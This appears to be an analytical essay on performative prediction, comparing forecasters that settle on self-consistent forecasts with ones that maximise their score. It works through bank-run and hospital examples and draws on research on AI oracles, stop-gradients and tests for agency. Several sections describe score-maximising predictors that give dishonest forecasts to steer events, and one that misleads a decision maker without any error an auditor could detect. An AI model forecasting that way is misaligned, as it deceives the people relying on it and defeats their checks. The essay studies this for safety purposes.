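If f is a straight line with slope s, a forecast at distance d from the self-consistent one has a gap of −(1 − s)d. Each revision that closes a share λ of that gap multiplies the distance by 1 − λ(1 − s). Revision settles if this multiplier is between −1 and 1. With full revision (λ = 1), the multiplier is s. For the traffic service, s is −1, so the distance never shrinks.

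When the slope is below −1, the audience overreacts and full revision makes the forecast swing more and more widely. Smaller steps still let it settle if λ is below 2/(1 − s), the same rule that set the limit of 2/31 for the thermostat with a loop gain of −30. When the slope is above 1, the multiplier exceeds 1 for every positive λ, so smaller steps only make the forecast drift away more slowly.

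The Covid model shows how much the step size can matter. Suppose policy makers now phase in distancing as the forecast rises from 0.45 to 0.55, and the chance of an outbreak falls steadily from 1 to 0 over that range. The reaction function is continuous again, and 0.5 is self-consistent, but the slope at that point is −10. With full revision, a forecast of 0.49 moves to 0.6 and then alternates between 0 and 1. If the forecaster instead closes a tenth of the gap between the forecast and the resulting chance of an outbreak each time, the forecast moves from 0.49 to 0.501 to 0.4999 and converges to 0.5.

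### Slopes and endpoints

Most reaction functions are curved, but a smooth curve is nearly straight close to any point. A self-consistent forecast is therefore an attractor under full revision if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1, and it repels nearby forecasts if the slope is above 1 or below −1. This test applies only near the point, so it doesn't give the size of the attractor's basin.

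A stronger condition guarantees a single endpoint. Suppose the slope is never larger in size than some number L below 1. Then the distance between f(p) and f(q) is at most L times the distance between p and q, so revising any two different forecasts brings them closer together. Revision leaves self-consistent forecasts unchanged, so there can't be two of them. Every starting point leads to the same forecast, and each revision multiplies the remaining distance by at most L. Oesterheld and colleagues cite Banach's fixed point theorem for uniqueness. The newspaper that settles on 0.4 meets this condition with L = 0.5.

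If everyone is a hermit, f falls as p rises, so the gap falls too and can be zero at most once. This means there is at most one self-consistent forecast. If f is also continuous, there is exactly one, but full revision may swing around it forever. If everyone is a tracker and f is continuous, full revision never changes direction. Since the forecast must stay between 0 and 1, it always settles at a self-consistent value, though there may be several such values.

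In Palacio-Vera's own model the audience learns too, revising its expectations after a wrong forecast. He finds that when hermits make up a significant share of the group, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't. The main obstacle is then the forecaster's credibility.

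### The bank run worked through

The bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues has the reaction function

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The slopes and revision paths below are calculated from this published function. Its slope at forecast p is −0.035 + 4.8p − 4.5p², which equals 0.4 at p = 0.1, 1.225 at p = 0.6 and 0.64 at p = 0.9. Each revision removes about 60% of the distance to 0.1 when the forecast is very close to 0.1, and about 36% of the distance to 0.9 when it is very close to 0.9. Near 0.6, each revision increases the distance from 0.6 by more than 20%.

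| Number of full revisions | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 4 | 0.367 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.263 | 0.824 |
| 8 | 0.166 | 0.858 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |
| 12 | 0.103 | 0.891 |

Oesterheld and colleagues make the general point that where repeated revision ends up depends on accidents such as where it started, whereas a forecaster that compared the available forecasts to find the one with the best expected score would have a reason to choose between them.

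Rounding could also make the newspaper stop somewhere else. If it rounds to whole percentage points after each revision, a forecast of 61% produces a chance of about 61.2%, which rounds back to 61%. The same happens with any first guess from 58% to 62%. Four of those five forecasts are slightly wrong. The fifth, 60%, is correct, but without rounding, revision would move away from it after the slightest disturbance.

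Changing the method of calculation has a larger effect. In Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations, the next forecast is the point where the tangent to the graph of the gap at the current forecast reaches zero. Starting from 0.5, the method reaches exactly 0.6 in one step. Starting from 0.7, it goes to 0.55, then to about 0.598, and on to 0.6. So a newspaper using Newton's method would announce 0.6 from either starting point, while one using ordinary revision would announce 0.1 or 0.9. Both newspapers could have the same knowledge of their readers and the same standard of accuracy. Their announcements would differ because of their arithmetic, so the difference would not show that they wanted different things for the bank.

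### Repeated retraining

Machine learning has its own version of forecast revision. A company trains a model, people react to its predictions, the data change, and the company retrains the model on the new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded this field, shows when the process settles. One of its examples is a bank that charges borrowers more interest if it expects them to default, which makes default more likely.

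At each round of what they call repeated risk minimization, the company picks the model with the smallest average error on the data that the last model produced. A model is performatively stable if it already has the smallest error on the data that its own use produces, so that retraining would return the same model. Their condition for reaching such a model involves three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity of the data: how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model's settings.
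- β, the smoothness of the error: how much a shift in the data can change the direction in which training pushes the model.
- γ, the curvature of the error: how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best settings.

Retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point if ε is less than γ/β. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ, so εβ/γ takes the place of L. If the model is a single probability and its error is the squared difference from the outcome, β and γ are equal and ε is the largest absolute slope of f. The condition is then the same as before: the absolute slope must stay below 1.

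Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is dropped. In one counterexample, the model has a single setting θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the error is proportional to y × θ. The stable setting is 0. If θ starts slightly above 0, y is positive, so retraining sets θ to −1, which minimizes the error for that outcome. That makes y negative, so the next retraining sets θ to 1. The model keeps alternating between −1 and 1 however small ε is, because the error has no curvature and, unless y is 0, is smallest at one end of the range.

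*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, likewise stresses that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails. It may still converge, however. In the bank-run example, the slope of f rises to about 1.245 near p = 0.53, which breaks the condition, yet full revision settles from every first guess. Without the condition, though, there is no guarantee that every first guess leads to the same endpoint.

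Real companies also have limited data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that with enough samples in each round, and a sensitivity below half the usual limit, retraining very probably gets close to the stable model and stays there. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining converges for a broader class of problems if it also uses data from earlier rounds. The traffic service gives an idea of why. The chance of a jam is 0.8 after a forecast of 0.2, and 0.2 after a forecast of 0.8, so a service that pooled equal amounts of data from both rounds would forecast 0.5.

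Perdomo went further in 2025 by dropping the assumption that people react smoothly. He was responding to the 1954 proofs, which showed that accurate public forecasts exist but gave no efficient way to find them. In his procedure, the forecaster publishes predictions over many rounds, observes the outcomes, and adjusts its prediction rule after each round. After the last round, it makes each new forecast with a rule picked at random from all those it has used. Apart from a term that depends on the learning method, the guaranteed limit on its average error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds make it ten times smaller.

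This works even for the original Covid model, which has no self-consistent forecast, because choosing the forecast at random weakens what counts as accurate. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin and announces either 0.50 or 0.51. After 0.50, policy makers do nothing and the outbreak happens, while after 0.51 they impose distancing, which prevents it. Outbreaks therefore follow half of the announcements, which matches the average forecast almost exactly. But separate records for 0.50 and 0.51 would show that each forecast was wrong by about 0.5. The algorithms that Perdomo uses guarantee accuracy only under tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. His result is an advance on the 1954 proofs, but it doesn't produce a number p with f(p) = p where none exists.

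### Reaching a self-consistent forecast unintentionally

The forecasters so far have followed a procedure that somebody designed to deal with the effects of forecasts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* (Maxwell, 2019) describes three ways an advanced predictor could arrive at a self-consistent forecast without anyone intending it. Its arguments concern an imaginary system, the Predict-O-Matic, and it reports no experiments.

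Suppose the system forecasts by writing a story about the future and revising parts of it to fit the rest. It has also learned from experience to treat a certain predictor as always right. If the story has that predictor announce one thing and something else happen as a result, the story is implausible, so the system changes the announcement to match the result. The new announcement would have a different result, so the system revises again until the two agree. The predictor could be the system itself or another machine, so the process doesn't require self-awareness.

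In a later comment, Maxwell doubted that this would always happen. If the announcement is changed to fit the events, the events may no longer fit the new announcement, in which case changing either one doesn't make the whole story more plausible. He still expected a good search method to end at a self-consistent story, since such stories are among the most plausible available. A system might also consider a million stories at once and discard those in which the trusted predictor turns out to be wrong. Unlike step-by-step revision, this search could keep 0.6 as well as 0.1 and 0.9 in the bank run example, because discarding inconsistent stories doesn't depend on the slope of f.

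A predictor that tries to predict the effects of its own forecast may simulate itself simulating itself, and so on. Maxwell supposes that each copy underestimates its computing power and gives the next copy less to work with, until one near the bottom crashes. The copy above it predicts what would happen after a crash. Each copy further up predicts what would happen if the predictor announced the forecast from the copy below, so each layer carries out one full revision.

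The forecast then depends on the depth of the simulation. Suppose the chance of a bank run after a crash is 0.5. With the bank-run function, the copies above the crash would forecast 0.5, 0.476, 0.446 and 0.410. If the fourth copy were the real predictor, it would announce 0.41 and the chance of a run would become 0.37, so its forecast would not be self-consistent. With f(p) = 1 − p, the forecast would depend on whether the number of layers was odd or even.

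People might ask the predictor the same question repeatedly, with each answer taking account of how they reacted to the last one. The number changes each time until the predictor begins to repeat itself. Two predictors that have no information about themselves could go through the same process together if each received the other's forecasts. A capable predictor might also predict the whole exchange and give the final answer immediately.

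Heitzig shows that repeated questioning leads to a self-consistent forecast if a higher answer never lowers the probability of the event. The process starts from the chance the event would have had without an answer, which replaces the first guess and determines which basin the process is in. Heitzig would still rather have the oracle report a set of values. As a remedy, Maxwell suggests asking what would happen if people ignored the prediction. Heitzig objects that people who read the answer are no longer in the situation it describes, so it may be wrong for the world they live in.

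### Learning in markets

Economists have long studied a similar process in which no single forecaster is in charge. In a rational expectations equilibrium, people's beliefs about the economy lead them to act in ways that make those beliefs correct. For example, each firm chooses its output according to what it expects other firms to produce, and the total turns out as they all expected. There is often more than one such equilibrium. In a model of money presented by QuantEcon, prices can follow the money supply or rise in a speculative bubble, and bubbles of any size are consistent with correct expectations. Evans and Honkapohja, in *Learning dynamics*, describe learning as a way of selecting among equilibria, because people who estimate from past data how the economy works may approach some equilibria and move away from others. Desgranges and Gauthier (2013) report a 1992 result by the economist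 Guesnerie that, in one class of models, an equilibrium is stable if and only if the sensitivity of the outcome to people's beliefs is less than one. The people in these models have aims, such as making a profit, but choosing an equilibrium for the whole economy isn't one of them. If several equilibria are stable under learning, people's initial expectations can determine which one the economy reaches.

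## How does a forecaster that settles differ from one that seeks the best score?

The newspaper settles on a 40% chance of a bank run by repeatedly correcting its forecast to match what its readers would do. It could instead work out how well each possible forecast would score once readers had reacted, and print the one with the best score. The two methods often give different forecasts, even with the same readers and the same way of scoring. The second method is also much closer to what people ordinarily mean by pursuing an outcome.

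### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule awards points based on the probability a forecaster announced and the outcome. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who announces probability p scores 1 − 2(1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − 2p² if it doesn't. Announcing 0 or 1 therefore scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, while announcing 0.5 scores 0.5 either way.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Announcing 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.58. Announcing 0.5 gives 0.5, and announcing 1 gives only 0.4. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's real belief always does at least as well as stating anything else, and strictly proper if it always does better. The quadratic rule is strictly proper. If the event's actual chance is q, the expected score is

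S(p, q) = 1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

The first penalty is for error, and it disappears when p equals q. The second is for the uncertainty of the event, and it is largest when q is 0.5. A forecaster with no influence on q can only reduce the first penalty, so it does best by reporting its honest estimate of q.

A forecaster whose announcement changes q can reduce both. Most of the theory of scoring rules leaves this case out. Boeken and colleagues point to a 1956 paper in which J. McCarthy explicitly assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the event.

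### Two ways of using the score

A maximiser is a forecaster that accounts for its own influence on the outcome. It announces the forecast p that maximises its score, S(p, f(p)), so when it compares two forecasts, it also compares the worlds they would produce.

A reviser starts with a forecast, works out the chance q that would result from it, and treats q as fixed. It then picks the p that maximises S(p, q), makes that its new forecast, and repeats. Machine learning researchers call a forecast performatively optimal if a maximiser would choose it and performatively stable if a reviser would leave it unchanged.

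A reviser can rest only at a self-consistent forecast. If it rests at p*, then p* must maximise S(p, q) with q fixed at f(p*). Only the term −2(p − q)² depends on p, and it is largest when p = q. So p* = f(p*), which means p* is self-consistent. Conversely, if f(p*) = p*, then p* is already the best forecast for q, so the reviser stays there. Because the maximum is at p = q, each step replaces p with f(p), which is the full revision in the earlier examples. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the reviser rests only at self-consistent forecasts, and at all of them, under every strictly proper rule.

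Programmers have a name for holding q fixed. Many learning systems improve by following a gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the forecast changes. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat some quantity as constant when calculating that rate. For the quadratic score, the complete rate of change is

4(f(p) − p) + (4p − 2) × (slope of f at p).

The first term is four times the gap, and following it moves the forecast towards what would happen. The second term comes from making the event easier to predict. A stop-gradient on f(p) removes the second term, and a forecaster that takes small steps along the first closes a fraction of the gap with each step.

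Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe the difference as a game between two parts of one system. One part chooses the forecast to match the system's beliefs about the world, and the other updates those beliefs to allow for the forecast. If the two parts move simultaneously, neither can improve its own result only when the forecast is self-consistent. If the forecasting part moves first and foresees the other's response, it becomes a maximiser. Treutlein and Hudson think a system could come to work in the first way after training on historical data, because no prediction can change the past and so learning to influence events would bring no advantage. (Some training methods get round the block, for instance by comparing whole learning procedures on their total scores.)

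### What the maximiser tells the bank's depositors

In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-consistent. The figures below are calculated from their published reaction function, using the quadratic score.

| Forecast p | Chance of a run, f(p) | Penalty for error | Penalty for uncertainty | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.013 | 0.149 | 0.838 |
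| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.005 | 0.151 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.006 | 0.102 | 0.892 |

The maximiser announces that a run is certain. This makes a run 94.6% likely, so the forecast is slightly wrong, but it scores better than any other because the outcome is so predictable. A reviser that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.1 and scores 0.82. The maximiser scores 0.072 points higher, but its forecast makes a run nearly certain instead of 10% likely.

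Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the performance of any new prediction into learning, which is doing well in the world as it currently is, and steering, which is moving the world to where prediction is easier. Suppose the newspaper currently prints 0.5, which makes the chance of a run 0.476. If readers kept behaving as they do now, announcing a certain run would score −0.048 on average, far worse than leaving the forecast alone. After readers react, it scores 0.892, and the difference of 0.94 is all steering. A reviser at 0.5 evaluates every alternative under current behaviour, so it has no reason to announce a certain run.

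The maximiser does not always make bank runs more likely. For the newspaper that always settles on 0.4, because its readers respond according to f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the self-consistent forecast scores 0.52. A forecast of zero leaves a 20% chance of a run and scores 0.6, so the maximiser forecasts zero. That forecast is twenty percentage points too low, but it makes a run half as likely as it would be after the self-consistent forecast. In both examples the maximiser moves events towards whichever extreme it can predict best.

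### How often is the best-scoring forecast dishonest?

A forecaster that settles on a self-consistent forecast almost always gives a different forecast from one that seeks the best score, according to a theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues. If a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being self-consistent. The theorem leaves out forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If predicting an outcome with certainty makes it certain, that forecast is self-consistent and gets a perfect score.

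The formula for the rate of change shows why, at least for two outcomes. At a self-consistent forecast the gap is zero, so the first term vanishes. The forecast can be the best one only if the second term vanishes too, which requires the forecast to be exactly 0.5 or the reaction function to be flat at that point. Otherwise, a slightly inaccurate forecast scores better. In the bank-run example, raising the forecast from 0.9 to 0.91 barely reduces accuracy, because the penalty depends on the square of a tiny error, but it raises the score by about 0.01 by making a run more predictable.

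How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the resulting probability depends on how strongly people react to it. With the quadratic rule and two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound limits the gap to half the steepest slope of f. In the newspaper example, the slope of 0.5 allows an error of up to 0.25, and the actual error was 0.2. When people barely react, the best-scoring forecast is therefore close to an honest one. This fits the observation in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a stable solution can be a good approximation to the optimal one under certain assumptions.

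Changing the scoring rule solves only part of the problem. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some proper rules keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest, given a limit on how strongly people react. But these rules penalize the same error much more at some probabilities than at others. A person paid this way might lose millions of dollars for a mistake near 2/3 and a few cents for one near 1/2, and an AI system trained this way might predict badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, this approach fails because every proper rule leaves some error that grows with the forecaster's influence.

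To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for events with five possible outcomes. They dropped 52 runs that took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the best-scoring forecast differed on average by 0.100 from the probabilities it produced and by 0.152 from the self-consistent forecast. These are straight-line distances across all five probabilities. Wrongly moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives an error of 0.1, and moving about eleven gives a distance of 0.152. Half of the runs had errors below 0.076.

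Errors of that size would matter to anyone relying on the forecasts, but randomly generated reactions are not a sample of real audiences. The factors that correlated with the errors are more informative than their size. Errors were larger when people reacted more strongly (a correlation of 0.31) and when the self-consistent forecast was further from giving all five outcomes equal chances (0.41).

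A maximiser can also steer decisions without making a detectable error. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a decision maker asks how likely each of two options is to succeed and takes the more promising one. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports both correctly, the decision maker takes the first option, and the expected score is 0.5 on the scale used here. If it reports 20% for the first option instead, the decision maker takes the second, and the correct forecast of 25% for that option has an expected score of 0.625. The false forecast is never tested, because nobody tries the first option. An auditor who compared the forecaster's predictions with events would find no errors, even though the decision maker's chance of success had fallen from 50% to 25%.

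Boeken and colleagues also prove that no ordinary scoring rule makes correct forecasts the best choice in every situation of this kind. Their main alternative is to grade only the error and leave out the uncertainty. In the bank-run example, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would then be equally good, and forecasting a run with certainty would be worse. This grading requires an estimate of how likely the outcome was once the forecast was made, and their method needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast to make that estimate. It would suit a hospital that makes similar predictions for many patients, but not a newspaper forecasting a run on one bank, because the newspaper sees only one outcome.

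A forecaster that searches for a match between forecast and event can settle on stable forecasts that get the worst possible score. In a small example from Perdomo, announcing any probability up to 0.5 makes the event one percentage point more likely than announced, and announcing any higher probability makes it one percentage point less likely. As in the Covid case, a forecaster can pass the usual tests of accuracy by picking at random between 0.5 and a number just above it. Its average squared error is then about 0.25, the highest that any forecast in the example can produce. A forecaster seeking the best score would announce 0 or 1, which would reduce the error to 0.01.

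### Does the reviser have any goal?

Oesterheld and colleagues think a system that settles could be safer because, besides being honest, it "does not optimize its choice of fixed point for any goal". The reviser's dependence on its first guess isn't enough to support this claim.

If a maximiser improves its forecast in small steps, without comparing all the possibilities, its final forecast also depends on where it starts. In the bank-run example, one that starts at 0.5 moves down and stops at about 0.03, which scores higher than any nearby forecast. It never reaches the higher score at 1, even though it accounts for its influence on readers at every step.

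Changing the reward gives a better test. Suppose the bank offers the newspaper a bonus of 0.1 points if no run happens. With the same reaction function, the total expected reward is now 0.897 for announcing that a run is certain and 0.936 for a forecast of 0.03. A maximiser that compares all the forecasts therefore switches from the first to the second. The reviser holds q fixed during each step, so it calculates the same expected bonus for every forecast. Its path from 0.5 to 0.1 doesn't change, and wouldn't even if the bonus were a thousand points. A bonus for causing a run would have no effect either.

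The two forecasters also respond differently when one proper scoring rule is replaced with another. The logarithmic rule, which is the usual basis for training language models, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under this rule, a forecaster that is certain and wrong gets an infinitely bad score, so the maximiser lowers its forecast from 1 to about 0.97. The reviser makes the same full revisions, because the expected score is best at p = q under every strictly proper rule.

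These tests support the claim of Oesterheld and colleagues as far as the bank is concerned. The reviser ends at a 10% chance of a run, but nothing in its procedure ranks that future above the others. The tests don't show that it has no goal at all, because each step still maximises a score for matching q. It seems that such a forecaster may have accuracy as a goal without having a goal for the world.

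Even saying that the reviser aims for accuracy may go too far. Suppose it scores p points if there is a run and 1 − p points if there isn't, where p is the probability it announces. This rule is improper, because the best announcement is always 0 or 1. Starting at 0.5, the reviser would calculate a 47.6% chance of a run, announce zero, and stay there even though the actual chance was then 8.1%. So the reviser follows its score, and it announces the probability it calculates only because somebody chose a proper rule.

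The traffic service alternates forever between 0.2 and 0.8 because each new forecast is the best possible one for the conditions that the last forecast produced. But announcing the new forecast changes those conditions, so each forecast is off by 0.6 and scores −0.04 on average. Announcing 0.5 every time would have scored 0.5. If the service aims at accuracy, it aims at accuracy about conditions that its own announcement is about to change. It may still have that aim, just as the patient whose hand shakes on the way to his mouth still means to drink. But a forecaster that aimed for accurate published forecasts would have reason to change its method after the first few failures, and full revision has no step for doing so.

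Ordinary learning methods do better in such cases, and they need no goal for the world either. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study learners with "no regret". Over many rounds, such a learner does almost as well on average as the best single model would have done on the same data. If the learner then picks at random among all the models it has used, the result is approximately stable, however people react. The comparison keeps the data fixed, although a different model would have produced different data, so it ignores the model's effect on the data, as a stop-gradient does. The result covers common methods such as gradient descent under suitable conditions. Finding a single stable model, even where one exists, can belong to a class of problems with no known fast general method.

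Treutlein and Hudson, who favour settling, warn that oracles with stop-gradients may still optimise outcomes in order to find self-consistent forecasts. They don't explain how, but one possibility is that a system explicitly told to find such a forecast might search through many possible announcements, including elaborate ones, and rule out those to which people would respond unpredictably. It would then be selecting futures in which it could be right. That is a goal for the world, though a very minimal one, and the step-by-step reviser doesn't have it.

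### Harm without a goal

A forecaster can damage the world without having a goal for it. In the bank-run example, the reviser that starts at 0.7 ends at 0.9, where its forecast is accurate and the chance of a run is 90%.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a less artificial example from medicine. A hypothetical hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. It trains a model to predict from a tumour's growth rate whether the patient will live another six months, and treats only those with better prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But they are the patients who would have benefited, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. They now die sooner,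 and the model separates survivors from non-survivors even more clearly than before.

Suppose 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it, and a hospital treats only patients whose forecast is above 50%. The model has learned from records of treated patients, so it forecasts 40%. The hospital withholds treatment, and survival falls to 20%. After retraining on the new records, the model correctly forecasts 20%. This is the only self-consistent forecast for these patients, because any other would be wrong once the hospital acted on it. A maximiser would also choose 20%, so a stop-gradient would make no difference to these patients. The harm comes from the hospital's rule for using the forecast.

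Monitoring would probably miss the harm. Hospitals often check a model by the probability that it gives a higher forecast to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. In numerical experiments by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful models could raise this figure by more than 0.1. A helpful model can lower it. For example, if doctors give an effective treatment to everyone the model rates as likely to have a heart attack, fewer of those patients have heart attacks and the model scores worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model whose probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it is useless for the doctors' decisions, because its use has changed nothing.

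The forecaster with a goal isn't always the more harmful one. With one audience, the maximiser made a run almost certain, while a reviser starting at 0.5 left the risk at 10%. With the other, the maximiser's false reassurance halved the risk. Treutlein and Hudson nevertheless prefer the reviser because its reports are honest and it doesn't use its abilities to choose among outcomes. Their preference is stronger still for oracles that predict only what they can't influence. Where influence is unavoidable, one safeguard is to ask the reviser for a forecast only when there is a single self-consistent answer and that answer is safe to publish. This relies on the forecaster's honesty, so it wouldn't work with a maximiser.

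## What do tests for goals say about forecast revision?

A newspaper that revises its forecast of a bank run ends at 0.1 if its first guess is 0.5, and at 0.9 if its first guess is 0.7. If the newspaper has a goal, it might be a particular future, such as a 10% chance of a run, or it might be a gap of zero between the forecast and the chance of a run that the forecast brings about. These two candidates do very differently on the tests for goals that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed. The score maximiser is a useful comparison because its goal is plainly to get the best possible score.

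### Returning to the same forecast

The traditional signs of a goal are plasticity (reaching the same end from different starting points) and persistence (recovering from disturbances). Within a basin, the reviser shows both. It reaches 0.1 from any first guess below 0.6, and if something moves its forecast from 0.1 to 0.4, it returns to 0.1. Across the whole range of first guesses, it doesn't always reach the same end, although the gap is zero wherever it stops.

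*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of artificial creatures in a simulation called Lenia, discusses Heylighen's proposal to treat these signs as a matter of degree. On his view, a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances don't push it out of its basin. The reviser would then be more goal-directed at 0.1, where dislodging it takes an upward push of more than 0.5, than at 0.9, where a downward push of just over 0.3 is enough. But its procedure treats both forecasts the same way, and the basins differ in size because of how readers react.

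Suppose a ball sits in thick syrup on a track with valleys at 0.1 and 0.9 and a ridge at 0.6, and the track's steepness at each point is proportional to the gap there. The syrup keeps the ball from gathering speed, so it rolls downhill at a speed proportional to the steepness. A reviser that closes a small part of the gap each time follows the same path. Any test based only on the path must therefore give the same result for both.

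Heylighen excludes the ball in a bowl by considering only systems far from equilibrium, roughly those that need a continuing supply of energy. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* objects that this also excludes Lenia's creatures, since the simulation has no obvious energy variable, and suggests grading systems by the complexity of their attractors and basins instead. That would give little support to the idea that the reviser has a goal, because its landscape, a single line with two valleys, is about the simplest in which the end depends on the start.

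The reviser does better on Nagel's requirement that the variables be independent. Any forecast can occur with any reaction function, and if a programmer deletes the revision step, the forecast stays where it is. The revision step is therefore a separate part of the system, like the governor on a steam engine, whereas a ball in a bowl has no separate part that corrects its position.

### What would the reference value be?

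A control system compares what it senses with a reference value. The reviser's reference value can't be 0.4, even for the newspaper that always settles there, because the forecast and the chance of a run both move to 0.6 when more nervous readers react according to f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. Revision does bring the gap between the forecast and the chance back to zero, whereas the gap would have been 0.1 if the newspaper had kept printing 0.4. In Powers's terms, the forecast is the output and the gap is what the system controls.

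The gap between the final forecast and the actual chance of a run can be set, like the temperature on a thermostat. Suppose a cautious editor wants forecasts to end up five points above the actual chance, and has the program add 0.05 to f(p) at every revision. With the original readers, the newspaper now settles on a forecast of 0.5, and the chance of a run is 0.45. The editor has changed where the forecast settles without changing the readers. The ordinary reviser has the same setting at zero, but it has no setting for the chance of a run itself.

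A wrong model can also fool the reviser, as a lamp fools a thermostat. A newspaper that revises in private works from a model of its readers. If the model is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p but the readers' actual response is 0.3 + 0.5p, the newspaper announces 0.4 and the chance of a run is 0.5. Revision stops because the gap between the forecast and the resulting chance is zero in the model, although the actual gap is 0.1.

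These features make a gap of zero a much better candidate for a goal than any particular future. But a goal doesn't require them. The maximiser, for example, has no reference value, because it takes the best score available, whatever that is.

### A gap that grows before it closes

The gap sometimes grows as the forecaster revises, which one would not expect if its goal were a gap of zero. The table below is calculated from the bank-run function of Oesterheld and colleagues, with a first guess of 0.61.

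| Number of full revisions | Forecast | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.610 | 0.0022 |
| 5 | 0.627 | 0.0058 |
| 10 | 0.670 | 0.0138 |
| 15 | 0.759 | 0.0222 |
| 20 | 0.858 | 0.0123 |
| 25 | 0.894 | 0.0021 |

The gap grows for fifteen revisions in a row, to ten times its original size, and takes ten more to fall below that original size. Yet the gap is zero at 0.6, one percentage point from the first guess. A system that always moved in the direction that made the gap smaller would have reached 0.6 from there, and from every other first guess between 0.3 and about 0.77, nearly half the range. From all of those first guesses except 0.6 itself, the reviser goes to 0.1 or 0.9.

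The reviser moves away from a nearby forecast whose gap is zero, so one could conclude that a gap of zero isn't its goal. The only thing that improves at every step is its distance from 0.9, but the ball in syrup also gets closer to its resting point at every step.

But the reviser may just be a crude controller. Each revision would close the gap between the forecast and the chance of a run if that chance stayed the same, but near 0.6 the readers' reaction moves the chance further than the newspaper moved the forecast, so the gap widens. A hotel guest who mistakes the hot tap for the cold one also makes the shower hotter when she tries to cool it, though she still wants it cooler.

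The guest would soon try the other tap, but the reviser never compares one gap with the last. It calculates the gap at every step, so it has the information needed to detect that the gap is growing, but its procedure doesn't use it that way. We therefore can't claim that the reviser minimises the gap. We can still make the weaker claim that it uses the gap as an error signal, and that its revisions shrink the gap near 0.1 and 0.9 but widen it near 0.6.

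### Would it adapt if readers reacted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a more formal test. It defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

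An installed thermostat fails this test, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most systems trained by trial and error the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished system usually doesn't.

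The reviser seems to pass this test easily. When readers react differently, it settles on a different forecast, and nobody has to redesign it because it works out the readers' reactions itself. So on the simplest reading of the test, the reviser is more of an agent than a thermostat is.

But a thermometer also changes its reading when the world changes. To exclude such cases, Kenton and colleagues add conditions about what the adaptation is for. In their example, a mouse chooses left or right on slippery ice to reach some cheese. It adapts to how slippery the ice is and to where the cheese usually is. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice, so its position matters only as a means. If its choices had no effects at all, it would not adapt to anything, so it must have been adapting for the sake of those effects.

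We can apply the same conditions to the newspaper by sealing its forecast in an envelope until it is too late for anyone to withdraw money. The forecast then can't affect the bank, but the reviser still writes down 0.3 if the chance of a run is 0.3. It follows the chance of a run as a thermometer follows the temperature. The maximiser does the same, because an honest forecast gets the best score when the forecast can't influence the outcome.

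The forecast still affects the score, so suppose that the newspaper also gets a fixed score whatever it writes. A reviser that chooses each forecast by calculating which one would score best now has no reason to prefer any of them. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents don't change their behaviour without a reason, so by their conditions this reviser is an agent and cares about its score. Another reviser might have printed the same forecasts about the bank before the change, but by copying f(p) into p each time, without consulting any score. It would go on copying after the change, so it isn't an agent.

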